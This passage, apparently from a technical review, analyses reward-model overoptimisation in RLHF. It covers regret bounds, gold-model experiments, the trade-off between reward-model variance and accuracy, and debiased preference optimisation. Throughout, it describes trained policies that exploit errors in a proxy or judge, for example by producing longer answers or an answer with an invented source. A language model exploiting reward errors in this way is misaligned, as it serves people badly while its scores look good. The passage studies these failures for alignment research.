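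They tested this in simulators where the true reward is a formula written by the designers, so the question of whether it matches a person's wishes does not arise. One simulator controls insulin for patients with type 1 diabetes, with a proxy that emphasises the cost of insulin and a true reward that measures health. The starting policy scored −72.6 (in thousands) on the true reward. Optimising the proxy with no penalty lowered this to −599.0. A KL penalty on each action gave −73.4, no better than the start, and a chi-squared penalty on the occupancy measure gave −47.6. Each figure is a median over five runs at the best penalty strength for that method.

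For ordinary chatbots, which give one response to one prompt, the two kinds of penalty coincide. The chatbot experiment used a larger reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The starting policy scored 16.37, the KL penalty reached 16.81 and the chi-squared penalty reached 16.94. The KL figure varied by 0.27 between runs, so the advantage of chi-squared is not clear. Laidlaw and colleagues left out the comparison with a policy trained directly on the true reward because they found that enough optimisation could hack that reward too. The transfer inequality describes this situation, in which a policy can have low regret under the larger model and still serve people badly.

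### Perfect ranking is not enough

Reward models are usually judged by how often they agree on which of two responses is better, but this measure is a poor guide to regret, whether agreement is high or low. In the three-response example, both agreement and regret were high. With a KL penalty, regret can be large even when agreement is perfect.

A different reference, which scores A, B and C at 0.8, 0.79 and 0.1, ranks every pair as people do, and without a penalty its best policy would always give A. But the optimal policy at η = 0.1 depends on the size of the gaps between scores. It gives A 53% of the time and B 47%, because a gap of 0.01 justifies only a small move away from π0. Mean h is 0.61, barely above the starting policy's 0.60, and the regret under h is 0.12. At the same η, the reference that overrates the invented source has a regret of 0.01. An evaluation by agreement rate would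 therefore prefer the reference whose regret is about ten times higher.

At η = 0.02 the order reverses, and the perfect ranker has a regret of 0.14 while the other reference has 0.80. So even if we know how h orders all the responses, we can't determine which reference is better without also knowing the gaps and the penalty.

### More accurate reward models can be worse teachers

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a related effect on training speed. They define a reward model's accuracy as the share of pairs it ranks in the same order as the ground truth, and its reward variance as the variance of its scores over the current policy's responses. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give nearly the same score to all the likely responses.

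Their first theorem concerns policy gradient, the method most RLHF systems use to optimise the policy. Raising the expected reward by a fixed amount takes time at least of order V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance under the starting policy, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this lower bound. This is because a language model's gradient shrinks with the reward variance, and they show that the higher derivatives shrink too, so training can't quickly escape the flat region.

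They then prove that for any starting policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes progress arbitrarily slow, and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it fast. The inaccurate model scores one good response far above all the others and ranks the rest badly. The proof assumes exact gradients and a separate parameter for every response, which no real language model has.

The experiments used Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with the public reward model ArmoRM as the ground truth. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of responses from the policy and from an existing dataset, all labeled by ArmoRM. They also made a compressed version of ArmoRM that kept its ranking of every pair but brought the scores closer together.

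| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained only on the existing dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% |

The compressed model raised ArmoRM's score significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned models raised the score more than training on ArmoRM directly. Across the reward models, the gain in ArmoRM's score after one epoch correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of models, including one built to be accurate but slow to raise the score, and Razin and colleagues note that the correlation with accuracy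 is not negative in general.

Accuracy still matters over longer training. With a learned reward, the gains under ArmoRM levelled off sooner and could reverse. More accurate reward models tended to reach a given ArmoRM score at a lower KL divergence from the starting policy, which leaves less room for errors to grow under the change of measure.

The best reward model also depends on the language model being trained. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with each of four public reward models, the reward model that gave the highest ArmoRM score differed between language models. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score for every language model, but it was inaccurate, and the rise did not carry over to ArmoRM.

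"Better" here means better under ArmoRM, so the finding is a fidelity claim about how fast regret under a reference falls. A flat reward leaves a large optimisation error within a fixed training budget, and that error is part of the regret under r*. The other two terms cover whether ArmoRM's score tracks what people want. The result still undermines the common inference that a policy trained on a reference will do well by people because the reference has high agreement with them.

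### Biased labels and a lower bound

The bounds above say how bad the transfer gap can get. A lower bound would say how much of it no learner can avoid. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a 2025 working paper by a single author, Gaikwad, attempts to prove one for systematically biased labels. It imagines two worlds that share the same rewards except on a set of hard prompts, which make up a share α of all prompts. The learner doesn't know which world it is in. The loss from choosing the wrong world's policy is γ. On hard prompts, the label favours the truly better response with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. After n queries, according to the theorem, any learner's regret in the worse of the two worlds is at least

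(γ/4)·exp(−n·α·κ), where κ = 4ε·atanh(2ε)

The bound shrinks exponentially as labels accumulate, so it does not establish a permanent gap. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, it is 0.11γ after 100 queries and 0.00008γ after 1,000. The paper's subtitle, *Why the Gap Always Wins*, claims more than the bound supports.

The assumptions have problems too. Labels on all the other prompts are coin flips that give the learner no information, which is an odd model of the prompts on which feedback works. More seriously, when there are two responses, the two worlds produce the same label distribution. Suppose response a is better in one world, where the label favours a with probability ½ + ε. In the other world b is better and the label favours b with probability ½ − ε, so it again favours a with probability ½ + ε. The proof treats the two label distributions as different, which would be correct only if the label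 favoured the better response equally often in both worlds. But then the labels would be noisy but not misleading, and the theorem would be an ordinary result about how many noisy labels are needed.

Taken as written, the setup implies a stronger result than the theorem states, because no number of labels can distinguish the two worlds. On hard prompts, any policy's losses in the two worlds add up to γ, so it loses at least γ/2 in one of them, however large n is. The paper's remedy fails for the same reason. It gives the learner an oracle that flags hard prompts and lets it take a majority vote on them. The oracle shows where the labels are biased but not in which direction, and the vote comes out the same way in both worlds.

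The corrected version covers the earlier case of the persuasive wrong answer, where hurried raters give the same labels whichever answer is right. Only information from outside those labels can show which answer is right, for instance judgements from raters who have had time to check.

### Are the bad cases too rare to matter?

One might object that these are worst cases, because Response C appears once in a thousand samples and a real judge's mistakes are presumably small, scattered and unrelated.

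The objection is right if mistakes are like that. Suppose that h is normally distributed over π0's responses and that r* equals h plus independent normal noise with standard deviation s. Training on r* with a KL penalty then raises the mean of h exactly as much as training on h would. The regret under h is s²/(2η), which comes entirely from the extra KL penalty for fitting the noise. If s is 0.028, the root-mean-square disagreement in the three-response example, the regret at η = 0.02 is 0.02, compared with 0.80 in the example. The example has the larger regret because the same average disagreement is concentrated in one response instead of spread thinly over all of them.

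Rarity, however, offers much less protection than the objection implies, because optimisation raises the probability of responses that score highly. In the example, response C dominates the trained policy when η falls below 0.2/log(500), or 0.032. If C were a thousand times rarer, the threshold would be about 0.015. If it were a billion times rarer, at one in a trillion, the threshold would be about 0.007. Making a mistake a billion times less likely to appear in a test sample therefore lowers this threshold only four- or fivefold. The sample needed to find a mistake grows in proportion to its rarity, but the largest η at which the mistake matters falls only with the logarithm of its rarity.

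Real training can move a policy far enough from π0 for this to matter. To always give one particular response, a policy needs a KL divergence from π0 of log(1/p), where p is the probability of that response under π0. At a divergence of 25, a policy can concentrate on a response that π0 would give once in 72 billion attempts. With so many possible responses, a judge would have to avoid greatly overrating even those that nobody has ever sampled.

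The type of penalty changes how much a response's rarity protects against errors in the reference reward. In the three-response example at η = 0.02, with the mixed penalty of Huang and colleagues, the policy that is optimal for r* gives response C only about 1% of the time, and mean h is 0.79 instead of 0.12. Even at η = 0.001, mean h is 0.66, still above the starting policy. But the penalty restricts response C whether or not the reference is wrong. If people valued response C at 1.0, the same policy at η = 0.02 would still give it 1% of the time, and mean h would be 0.80, whereas a KL penalty would have brought it to nearly 1.

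## Experiments that use a model as the true reward

The first term of the transfer inequality is regret under the reference reward r*. To measure it, an experimenter must be able to score any response a policy gives, including new ones. People are too slow and expensive for that, so experimenters often use a trained model as r*.

### The gold-model protocol

The best-known version of this design, from a 2022 study of reward-model overoptimisation by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, has five steps.

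1. Choose a large reward model, the gold reward model, and treat its score as the truth.
2. Generate pairs of responses and let the gold model label them.
3. Train a smaller reward model on those labels, which gives r̂.
4. Optimise a policy against r̂.
5. Score the policy with the gold model.

The ArmoRM experiments in the previous section followed much the same pattern. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, give the usual reason for it, which is that nobody has access to the reward function behind human preferences. (This Wen is not the Wen who studied misleading answers.)

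Because the experimenter can compute r* exactly, they can detect overoptimisation of r̂ by checking whether the gold score falls while the score under r̂ keeps rising. They can also vary the number of labels to see whether regret falls at the predicted rate, or compare the gold scores of two algorithms given the same number of labels.

A ranking of two algorithms carries over to people under a simpler condition than a regret bound does. For any two policies A and B, adding and subtracting r* gives

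E_A[h] − E_B[h] = (E_A[r*] − E_B[r*]) − (E_A[r* − h] − E_B[r* − h])

The human-best policy no longer appears in this comparison. If A leads B by 0.5 under the gold model, people also prefer A on average unless the gold model overrates A's responses by at least 0.5 more than it overrates B's. Errors that affect both policies equally cancel, but the errors in the three-response example were unequal. The policy trained at η = 0.02 led the one trained at η = 0.05 by 0.18 under r*, but r* overrated the first by 0.88 and the second by only 0.09. The first was therefore 0.61 worse for people.

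Xiong and colleagues trust a gold model more than a learned reward. Citing the 2022 study, they write that a ground-truth model, meaning either people or a very large model trained on diverse preference data, stays stable over a wide range of KL divergence and is more reliable when the responses change. The protocol can't test this claim about the large model because it defines that model's score as the true reward, so the model's errors never show up in the results.

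### Who labels and who scores

Experiments published beside the theorems follow the protocol to different degrees.

| Experiment | Policy trained | Who labels | Who scores | Same function? | Where the pairs come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, main run | Open-LLaMA, 3B | UltraRM-13B | UltraRM-13B, with GPT-4 as a check on 100 prompts | Yes, except for the check | Two responses from a fine-tuned 3B model; in the hybrid method, later pairs match the current policy against π0 |
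| Xiong and colleagues, larger run | Zephyr, 7B | UltraRM-13B | GPT-4 Preview, in AlpacaEval 2 | No | The current policy and a best-of-eight version of it |
| Xie and colleagues (XPO) | Llama 3, 8B | A Llama 3 8B preference model | Chat benchmarks and tests with answer keys | No | Two responses from the current policy |
| Huang and colleagues (χPO) | Pythia, 1B | People, in the TL;DR summarisation dataset | GPT-4o | No | A fixed dataset |
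| Wen and colleagues | Llama 3, 8B | An existing preference dataset with some labels flipped | Each of ten reward models in turn | No | A fixed dataset |

Only the experiment in the first row measures performance under the function that supplied the labels, which is the quantity the regret theorems are about. The others add a second function, which gives some information about the transfer gap but makes the results harder to interpret as tests of the theorem. None of the five experiments estimates how regret falls as labels accumulate, so none tests a rate.

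### UltraRM as the truth

Xiong and colleagues started from Open-LLaMA-3B-V2, a small public language model, and the "helpful" part of Anthropic's public dialogue data. UltraRM-13B, a reward model built on LLaMA 2, supplied the labels. Offline methods received 77,000 labelled pairs. The hybrid method received 25,000 of those and then used the remaining 52,000 labels on new responses over three rounds, so every method used the same number of labels. The penalty η was 0.1 throughout.

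The experiments compared DPO and the hybrid method with three others. SFT (supervised fine-tuning) trains on the preferred responses. RSO (rejection sampling optimisation) first fits a reward model r̂ to the offline labels. It then generates many responses, keeps a random subset chosen to resemble samples from the optimal policy for r̂, and runs DPO on that subset using labels from r̂. RSO can reject nearly all of its candidates. If the best response scores 1 point above an average one, then at η = 0.1 only about one candidate in 22,000 survives. Multi-step RSO approaches the same target policy in stages, and with eleven stages about 40% of candidates survive each one. Neither version of RSO uses new labels from UltraRM.

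| Method | Gold reward | Win rate over DPO, by UltraRM | Win rate over DPO, by GPT-4 | Gold reward, new domain | By UltraRM, new domain | By GPT-4, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.27 | – | – | −0.21 | – | – |
| DPO | 2.15 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| RSO | 2.25 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 1.89 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Multi-step RSO | 2.59 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 2.41 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Hybrid | 2.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 2.46 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

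With equal numbers of labels, new comparisons gave better results under UltraRM than old ones, consistent with the online theory. Each round of the hybrid method gave a better trade-off between gold reward and KL divergence than the round before.

Xiong and colleagues used UltraRM to choose the DPO checkpoint, as well as for labelling and scoring. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss usually did not have the highest gold reward, which could appear after two or three passes through the data. Choosing the checkpoint by gold reward makes DPO a stronger baseline, but a developer whose labels come from people has no gold reward function to use for this.

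The "new domain" columns use 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, another public dataset. These prompts were new to the policies but not to UltraRM, whose training data included both UltraFeedback and the Anthropic dialogues. The columns therefore test whether the policies generalise, but provide little evidence of how UltraRM behaves on unfamiliar material.

Xiong and colleagues also treat the drop in gold reward between the two domains as a measure of robustness. The drop was 0.44 for DPO and 0.21 for the hybrid. But the reward of the SFT model, which had no preference training, fell by 0.48, so part of the drop probably reflects the general level of UltraRM's scores on those prompts, which preference comparisons can't determine. Measured as a gain over SFT, the hybrid did better in the new domain (2.67) than in the old one (2.40), and DPO did about equally well in both (1.92 and 1.88).

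### What the GPT-4 check adds

UltraRM was used to train the policies, so it is useful to evaluate them with a model that wasn't. GPT-4 compared each method's answers with DPO's on 100 prompts per domain, with each pair presented in both orders. A win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5.

In all six comparisons, the win rates are lower when GPT-4 is the judge than when UltraRM is. Ties are a likelier explanation for this than the policies having learned to exploit UltraRM. In the counts Xiong and colleagues report, GPT-4 declared a tie on 34 to 54 of the 100 prompts, and every tie pulls the average towards 0.5. In the original domain, the hybrid won 42, lost 13 and tied 45. Excluding ties, it won 76% of the time, which is more than the 67% under UltraRM.

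The sample is also small. A rough 95% interval for the hybrid's 0.65 runs from 0.58 to 0.71, so the GPT-4 results do support the claim that the hybrid beats DPO in the original domain. RSO's 0.53 and multi-step RSO's 0.57 are compatible with no advantage.

In the new domain, multi-step RSO scored slightly higher than the hybrid under GPT-4 (0.60 to 0.59) but lower under UltraRM. The GPT-4 difference is far too small to be meaningful with 100 prompts. The paper's summary gives the hybrid 0.59, but its breakdown of 25 wins, 21 losses and 54 ties works out to 0.52. Those counts are identical to RSO's, so a copying error seems likely.

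GPT-4 is also a reference model, so its agreement with UltraRM is evidence of what people prefer only to the extent that the two don't share mistakes. The obvious candidate for a shared mistake is a preference for longer responses.

### Length

The hybrid's average response length rose from 161 after the first round to 243 after the second and 263 after the third. Xiong and colleagues say this may explain part of the gain, because many preference models favour longer answers. DPO's average was 241, RSO's 275 and multi-step RSO's 240.

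The hybrid leads DPO by 0.52 gold points, and its answers are 22 units (presumably tokens) longer. If UltraRM's only error were a fixed bonus for length, a rough calculation with the ranking formula shows that the bonus would have to be about 0.024 per unit to cancel this lead. Multi-step RSO leads DPO by 0.44 with answers of practically the same length, so a length bonus can't explain its lead. RSO had the longest answers and gained only 0.10. Length therefore doesn't seem to determine the ranking of methods in this experiment, though it could still inflate the improvement of all of them over SFT.

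Answer length mattered in the larger run. Xiong and colleagues started from Zephyr-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations, and ran three rounds of online DPO with UltraRM's labels. They evaluated the result on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 Preview compares a model's answers with its own. The win rate was 30.49%, and a statistical correction for answer length lowered it by about a fifth, to 24.17%.

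Xiong and colleagues suggest that UltraRM may favour long answers. The benchmark has a corrected version because its judge favours them. A labeller and a judge from different organisations, as these were, can therefore reward the same fault, and changing the scorer won't catch errors that both scorers share.

The corrected win rate still rose from round to round and ended well above those of offline DPO and of a method that imitates the highest-scoring responses. The 34.79% highlighted in the paper's introduction is also length-corrected, but it comes from a further run with a stronger reward model and a better set of prompts, so it isn't directly comparable to the 30.49%.

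Xiong and colleagues report that the corrected benchmark has a correlation of 0.98 with human annotators. This kind of correlation comes from ranking many models whose developers trained them in different ways, so it is good evidence that the benchmark separates strong chatbots from weak ones. It is weaker evidence about two versions of one model that differ only in how strongly they were optimized for the same reward, because a fault shared by the reward and the benchmark would then account for more of the difference between them.

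### XPO and a test with known answers

Xie and colleagues call their experiment a preliminary proof of concept. They added XPO's exploration bonus to an existing three-round DPO pipeline and kept the pipeline's starting model, prompts and preference model. The preference model has 8 billion parameters, as many as the policy, so the experiment doesn't test the larger, more capable annotator that the paper mentions elsewhere. The preference model also compares two responses directly, so its choices need not come from the single score per response that Bradley–Terry requires.

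The implementation differs from the algorithm in the theorem in two ways. It draws both responses from the current policy instead of taking one from π0, although Xie and colleagues warn that this can lead to poor exploration when η is small. It also shrinks the bonus over time and sets it to zero in the third round, so the last update is ordinary DPO on data that the earlier, exploring policies helped produce.

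| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.08 | 9.4 | 73.46 |
| DPO, round 1 | 23.27 | 19.2 | 77.79 |
| DPO, round 2 | 23.68 | 20.1 | 72.10 |
| DPO, round 3 | 27.33 | 24.9 | 72.93 |
| XPO, round 1 | 22.14 | 18.7 | 76.57 |
| XPO, round 2 | 24.65 | 23.2 | 75.51 |
| XPO, round 3 | 29.35 | 27.2 | 75.97 |
| Original pipeline's final model | 31.70 | 23.1 | 78.62 |

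The first two columns are chat benchmarks where a language model judges the answers. After three rounds, XPO leads DPO by 2.0 points on one and 2.3 on the other. Xie and colleagues caution that changing the random seed can shift these win rates by 3 to 4 points, so the lead could be noise. XPO used less data than the original pipeline, generating two responses per prompt where that pipeline generated eight and kept the best and worst. The final models from XPO and the original pipeline each score higher than the other on one of the two chat benchmarks.

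GSM8K is a set of math word problems with known answers, so its scores don't depend on a judge's preferences. Between the first and third rounds, DPO gained 5.7 points on Arena-Hard, which uses a judge, but lost 4.9 on GSM8K. A researcher who looked only at Arena-Hard would have seen steady improvement. Over the same rounds, XPO gained 8.5 points on Arena-Hard and lost only 0.6 on GSM8K.

The drop on GSM8K more likely came from how DPO used the labels, or from chance, than from the labeller preferring fluent wrong solutions to correct ones. The original pipeline, shown in the last row of the table, used the same preference model and reached 78.62 on GSM8K, above every DPO and XPO round. Chance is possible because each figure comes from a single run. Deciding between these explanations would take the labeller's own scores on the GSM8K answers, split by whether the answer is correct. The experiment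 doesn't include that comparison.

The other tests with answer keys gave mixed results. ANLI, which asks whether a statement follows from a passage, rose from 40.16 at the start to 47.72 for DPO and 48.09 for XPO after three rounds. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, rose from 53.43 to 61.79 for DPO and 59.74 for XPO. Scores on two knowledge tests changed much less. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, DPO ended at 63.55 and XPO at 63.72, up from 62.48. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, DPO ended at 28.73 and XPO at 29.49, slightly below the starting model's 30.37. Preference training for chat seems to have added little of the knowledge measured by MMLU and GPQA.

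### χPO and extreme overoptimisation

Huang and colleagues tested χPO with human labels and a model as the scorer, the reverse of the usual arrangement. The labels came from TL;DR, a dataset in which people compared short summaries of online posts. GPT-4o compared the trained policy's summaries with those of a baseline. The theorem bounds regret under the labellers' reward, so the experiment bears on the theorem only if GPT-4o agrees with the labellers about the trained policies' summaries.

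Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter policy with DPO and with χPO, varying the number of passes through the data (epochs) and using two values of the penalty weight η. The table gives win rates in per cent, with standard errors over three runs.

| η | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
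| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

With a weak penalty, DPO's summaries lost almost every comparison. GPT-4o's quirks as a judge could explain a difference of a few points, but hardly a fall in win rate from 56% to 0.5%, so the result doesn't depend much on how well GPT-4o's judgments match people's. It is the strongest evidence in the four papers that overoptimisation happens and that changing the penalty can prevent it.

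The experiment gives less support to the claim that χPO finds a better policy. At DPO's standard setting of η = 0.05 and one epoch, the two methods perform equally well within the error bars, and each gets its best result in the table. χPO's advantage is that it is less sensitive to bad settings. Huang and colleagues describe it as robust over two orders of magnitude of η, although the two values in the table are only one order apart.

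At equal η, χPO also kept the policy much closer to π0 than DPO did, as measured by KL divergence. Part of χPO's advantage at η = 0.005 may therefore come from a stronger penalty. Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence would separate the effect of the penalty's strength from the effect of its shape, which is what the theory is about.

The theorem assumes that training finds the exact maximum of the χPO objective, so the number of epochs shouldn't matter. In practice, χPO's win rate at η = 0.05 fell from 56.5% after one epoch to 48.0% after four. The choice of when to stop training is therefore part of the method, and the guarantee doesn't cover it.

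### Letting each reward model be the truth in turn

A result obtained with a single gold model may depend on that model. To address this, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B on the same preference dataset, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model then served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as the learned rewards, which makes 90 pairs.

For each pair they measured what share of the achievable improvement survives when one trains on the wrong reward:

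(V(π̂) − V(π0)) / (V(π_gold) − V(π0))

Here V is the average golden score, π̂ is the policy trained on the learned reward, and π_gold is a policy trained directly on the golden reward with identical settings. A value of 1 means nothing was lost. The experiments used two optimisation methods. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. PPO is a standard policy-gradient method, used here without a KL penalty.

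The main question was whether a learned reward's accuracy on a test set of pairs predicts this share. The correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO, so accuracy accounts for 57% of the variation with best-of-n and 41% with PPO. Policies trained on reward models of similar accuracy could still have quite different regret.

How well accuracy predicted regret depended on which pairs were in the test set. For PPO, accuracy predicted regret best on pairs where the golden model ranked the preferred response high and the rejected one in the middle. For best-of-n, the most useful pairs combined a middle-ranked response with a low-ranked one. Wen and colleagues attribute this difference to PPO's greater optimisation pressure, which moves the policy towards responses that the golden model ranks highly, so agreement on those responses matters more. The change of measure in the previous section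 leads to the same expectation, because it weights each error by how often the trained policy gives the response.

Accuracy on a subject also predicted regret on that subject poorly under strong optimisation. For mathematics prompts, the correlation between accuracy and outcome was 0.61 with best-of-n and 0.15 with PPO. Testing with five responses per prompt instead of two slightly raised the best correlations, from about 0.64 to 0.68 or 0.69, depending on the method.

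### When accuracy ought to be enough

There is a case in which accuracy would determine overoptimisation completely. Suppose the learned reward is the golden reward plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed over responses, with standard deviations s for the golden reward and u for the noise. Of every point that a response gains under the learned reward, on average

s² / (s² + u²)

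points are real. Accuracy depends on the same ratio of u to s. Wen and colleagues compute the relationship numerically because they find their equations too complex to solve, but it reduces to a short formula:

real share = cos²(π·(1 − accuracy))

where π is the number 3.14…, not a policy. To get it, note that the two rewards order a pair of responses differently with probability arctan(u/s)/π, a standard result for normal variables, and then substitute.

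| Accuracy | Share of the measured gain that is real |
|---|---|
| 65% | 21% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% |

Under these assumptions, a 75%-accurate reward model makes progress look roughly twice as large as it is, but golden reward keeps rising with more optimisation. Some best-of-n results don't fit the curve, which Wen and colleagues take as a sign of errors other than independent noise.

When the golden model was trained on unflipped labels, golden reward hardly fell as the policies moved away from π0, whichever learned reward they followed. When it was trained with 15% of labels flipped, golden reward declined noticeably for nearly all of the learned rewards. An experimenter who used only one of these golden models would have judged overoptimisation to be minor or serious depending on which one they picked.

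These curves also cover only small divergences from π0. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from π0 is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.2 for eight samples and 5.9 for a thousand. For this bound to reach 25, the figure that Xiong and colleagues cite for RLHF training, n would have to be about 200 billion. At that divergence, even the golden model that gave reassuring results might have given different ones.

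The ten models also share a starting point and a dataset, and differ only in which labels Wen and colleagues flipped, so they probably share any mistakes learned from that dataset. If the original labels favored long answers, for example, most of the models would too, and rotating among the ten would not reveal it. A more informative rotation would use reference models from different base models and datasets, and include people among the judges of the trained policies' outputs. None of the experiments in these four papers had people judge those outputs.

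## Guarantees about human preferences when most labels come from a judge

In the theorems so far, whoever supplies the labels also defines the true reward, so training on a judge's labels gives guarantees only about the judge's preferences. In a newer group of results, people define the true reward, a judge supplies cheap but biased labels, and a small set of human labels is used to estimate the bias.

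*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to DPO in a method called debiased direct preference optimisation (DDPO). The data consist of n response pairs labelled by both humans and the judge, and a larger number N labelled only by the judge. A developer can compare the human and judge labels on the n pairs. In this section, r* is the reward behind the human labels.

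### Correcting the loss

Take one pair and let g be the reward gap that the policy implies between its two responses. Let Z be 1 if the human labeller chose the first response and 0 otherwise, and let Ẑ be the judge's label, coded the same way. The DPO loss on a label Z is

ℓ(Z) = log(1 + e^g) − Z·g

DDPO minimises

(average of ℓ(Ẑ) over the N judge pairs) − (average of w·[ℓ(Ẑ) − ℓ(Z)] over the n human pairs)

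The first average is the loss a developer would use if they trusted the judge. The second estimates how much the judge's labels distort that loss. The weight w equals 1 when the same model wrote the responses in both sets.

Since the label enters the loss only through Z·g, the bracket equals (Z − Ẑ)·g, which is zero wherever the judge and the person agree. In an invented example, every prompt has a short answer and a padded one, and the policy can learn only one number, the gap g between them. The judge picks the short answer on 55% of 10,000 prompts. On 500 other prompts, the judge picks it 56% of the time and people pick it 73%. The corrected loss is smallest where the implied win rate is 0.55 + (0.73 − 0.56) = 0.72, a gap of 0.94. The judge's labels alone give a gap of 0.20. Pooling all 10,500 labels with equal weight hardly helps, giving a gap of 0.24.

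This is a form of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023 to combine a few real measurements with many model predictions. *DeDPO* (2026) applies a similar correction to preference training for diffusion models, using both human and synthetic labels.

When a person picks the first response and the judge picks the second, each increase of 1 in g lowers the correction part of the loss by w/n. If the judge's set has no similar pairs to counteract this, a flexible policy can memorise the disputed pairs and lower its loss indefinitely. The theorem rules this out by assuming bounded rewards. In practice, a developer would have to limit the gaps or stop training early.

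### What the weights correct

Developers may want to reuse human labels on responses from another model. The weight adjusts for that:

w = (π_J(a)/π_H(a))·(π_J(b)/π_H(b))

where π_J wrote the responses that the judge labelled and π_H wrote those that people labelled. Suppose π_H invents citations in 0.1% of its responses and π_J in 2%. Among 1,000 human-labelled pairs, about two contain an invented citation, and each of them gets a weight of about 20. Everything the correction can learn about the judge's attitude to invented citations then comes from two labels.

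The weights depend only on the probabilities of responses, so they can't correct for a mismatch in prompts. For example, the theorem doesn't apply if people labelled customer-service questions and the judge labelled coding questions.

### The DDPO bound

Write V(π) for the average of r* over a policy's responses, without the KL penalty, and π* for the policy that minimises the DPO loss with unlimited human labels. Xia and colleagues prove that

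V(π*) − V(π̂) = O( (1/(ηε))·[ √(d/N) + √(dν/n) + √ν·‖ŵ − w‖ ] )

- d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis index of the policy class, a measure of how many different patterns the class can fit.
- ν is the rate at which judge and human labels disagree on the same pair.
- ε is a lower limit on the probability that π0 gives any response, and also on w.
- ‖ŵ − w‖ is the root-mean-square error of the weights, if the developer has to estimate them.

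The √(d/N) term is sampling error from the judge's labels. The √(dν/n) term is the error in measuring the judge's bias, which shrinks with more human labels or a better judge. The last term disappears if the developer knows both models' probabilities, or if one model wrote all the responses. No term is a permanent penalty for bias, so even a judge that disagrees with people on 40% of pairs adds little error once n is large enough.

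In the transfer inequality, the disagreement between the reference and people stayed in the bound no matter how many labels the reference supplied. Here the developer makes up for that disagreement by collecting human labels.

### How many human labels is a judge worth?

The human labels contribute an error of order √(d/n) without a judge and √(dν/n) with one. At ν = 0.1 the latter equals √(d/(10n)), so 1,000 human labels with a judge reduce the error as much as 10,000 would without one. If N is 100,000, the judge's own sampling term adds about a third to this error.

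The factor of ten compares orders of magnitude and leaves out the constants, which are easy to find in the example with one gap to learn. An average of n human labels has variance p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share of people choosing the short answer. This variance is at most 0.25/n. The corrected average has variance (ν − b²)/n, where b is the difference between the judge's rate and the human rate, plus a small term for the judge's labels. With p near one half and ν = 0.1, using the judge reduces the variance about as much as collecting 2.5 to 2.8 times as many human labels. If ν is above 0.25 and the disagreements balance out, so that b = 0, the corrected estimate is noisier than the human labels alone.

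Randomness in people's labels limits both the accuracy of reward models and how small ν can be. An average ν of 0.1 is possible only if the typical majority is at least 90%. Under Bradley–Terry, a 90% majority corresponds to a reward gap of about 2.2. On questions where people are divided, even an excellent judge gives much less than a tenfold advantage over human labels.

The factor 1/ε is also a problem because it can be enormous for long answers. Suppose π0 writes a 100-token answer and gives each token a probability of one half. The whole answer has probability 2^−100, or about 10^−30, so the bound starts with a factor of 10^30. Taken literally, the bound guarantees nothing about long text, but it is still useful for seeing how the error depends on n, N and ν.

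### What the intent claim costs

Three things stand between the judge's labels and a claim about people.

The most obvious is the human labels themselves, drawn at random from the same kind of prompts as the judge's.

The human-labelled responses must also overlap with the responses that matter. In the earlier three-response example, a sample of 500 pairs from π0 could easily miss the answer with the invented source. The correction would then contain no information about that answer, and the judge's error would carry over to the policy. The theorem accounts for this through ε, which here would be at most that answer's probability under π0, 0.001. Since 1/ε multiplies a square root, the number of labels needed grows by a factor of at least a million.

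Finally, the human reward must be realizable. This assumption carries what people said about the labelled responses over to the rest.

Even then, the claim is only about the preferences of the people who supplied the n labels. Suppose the hurried raters from the persuasive-wrong-answer example supply them, and the judge picks the right answer 95% of the time. DDPO treats the judge's disagreement with these raters as bias and removes it, even where the judge is right. With the same π0 and η as before, the corrected policy again gives the wrong answer 69% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a policy trained on the judge alone.

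This problem has a good remedy because n is small. At three minutes each, 100,000 hurried labels take 5,000 hours. In a fifth of that time, a developer could collect 1,000 labels from people who spend an hour checking each answer, and use a judge for the remaining pairs. The reward behind those 1,000 labels should be much closer to the intent reward h.

### DIPO and its product term

DDPO relies on Bradley–Terry. To avoid that assumption, Xia and colleagues adapt identity preference optimisation (IPO), which maximises the probability that people prefer the policy's response to one from π0, minus the KL penalty. Their version, DIPO, has three steps.

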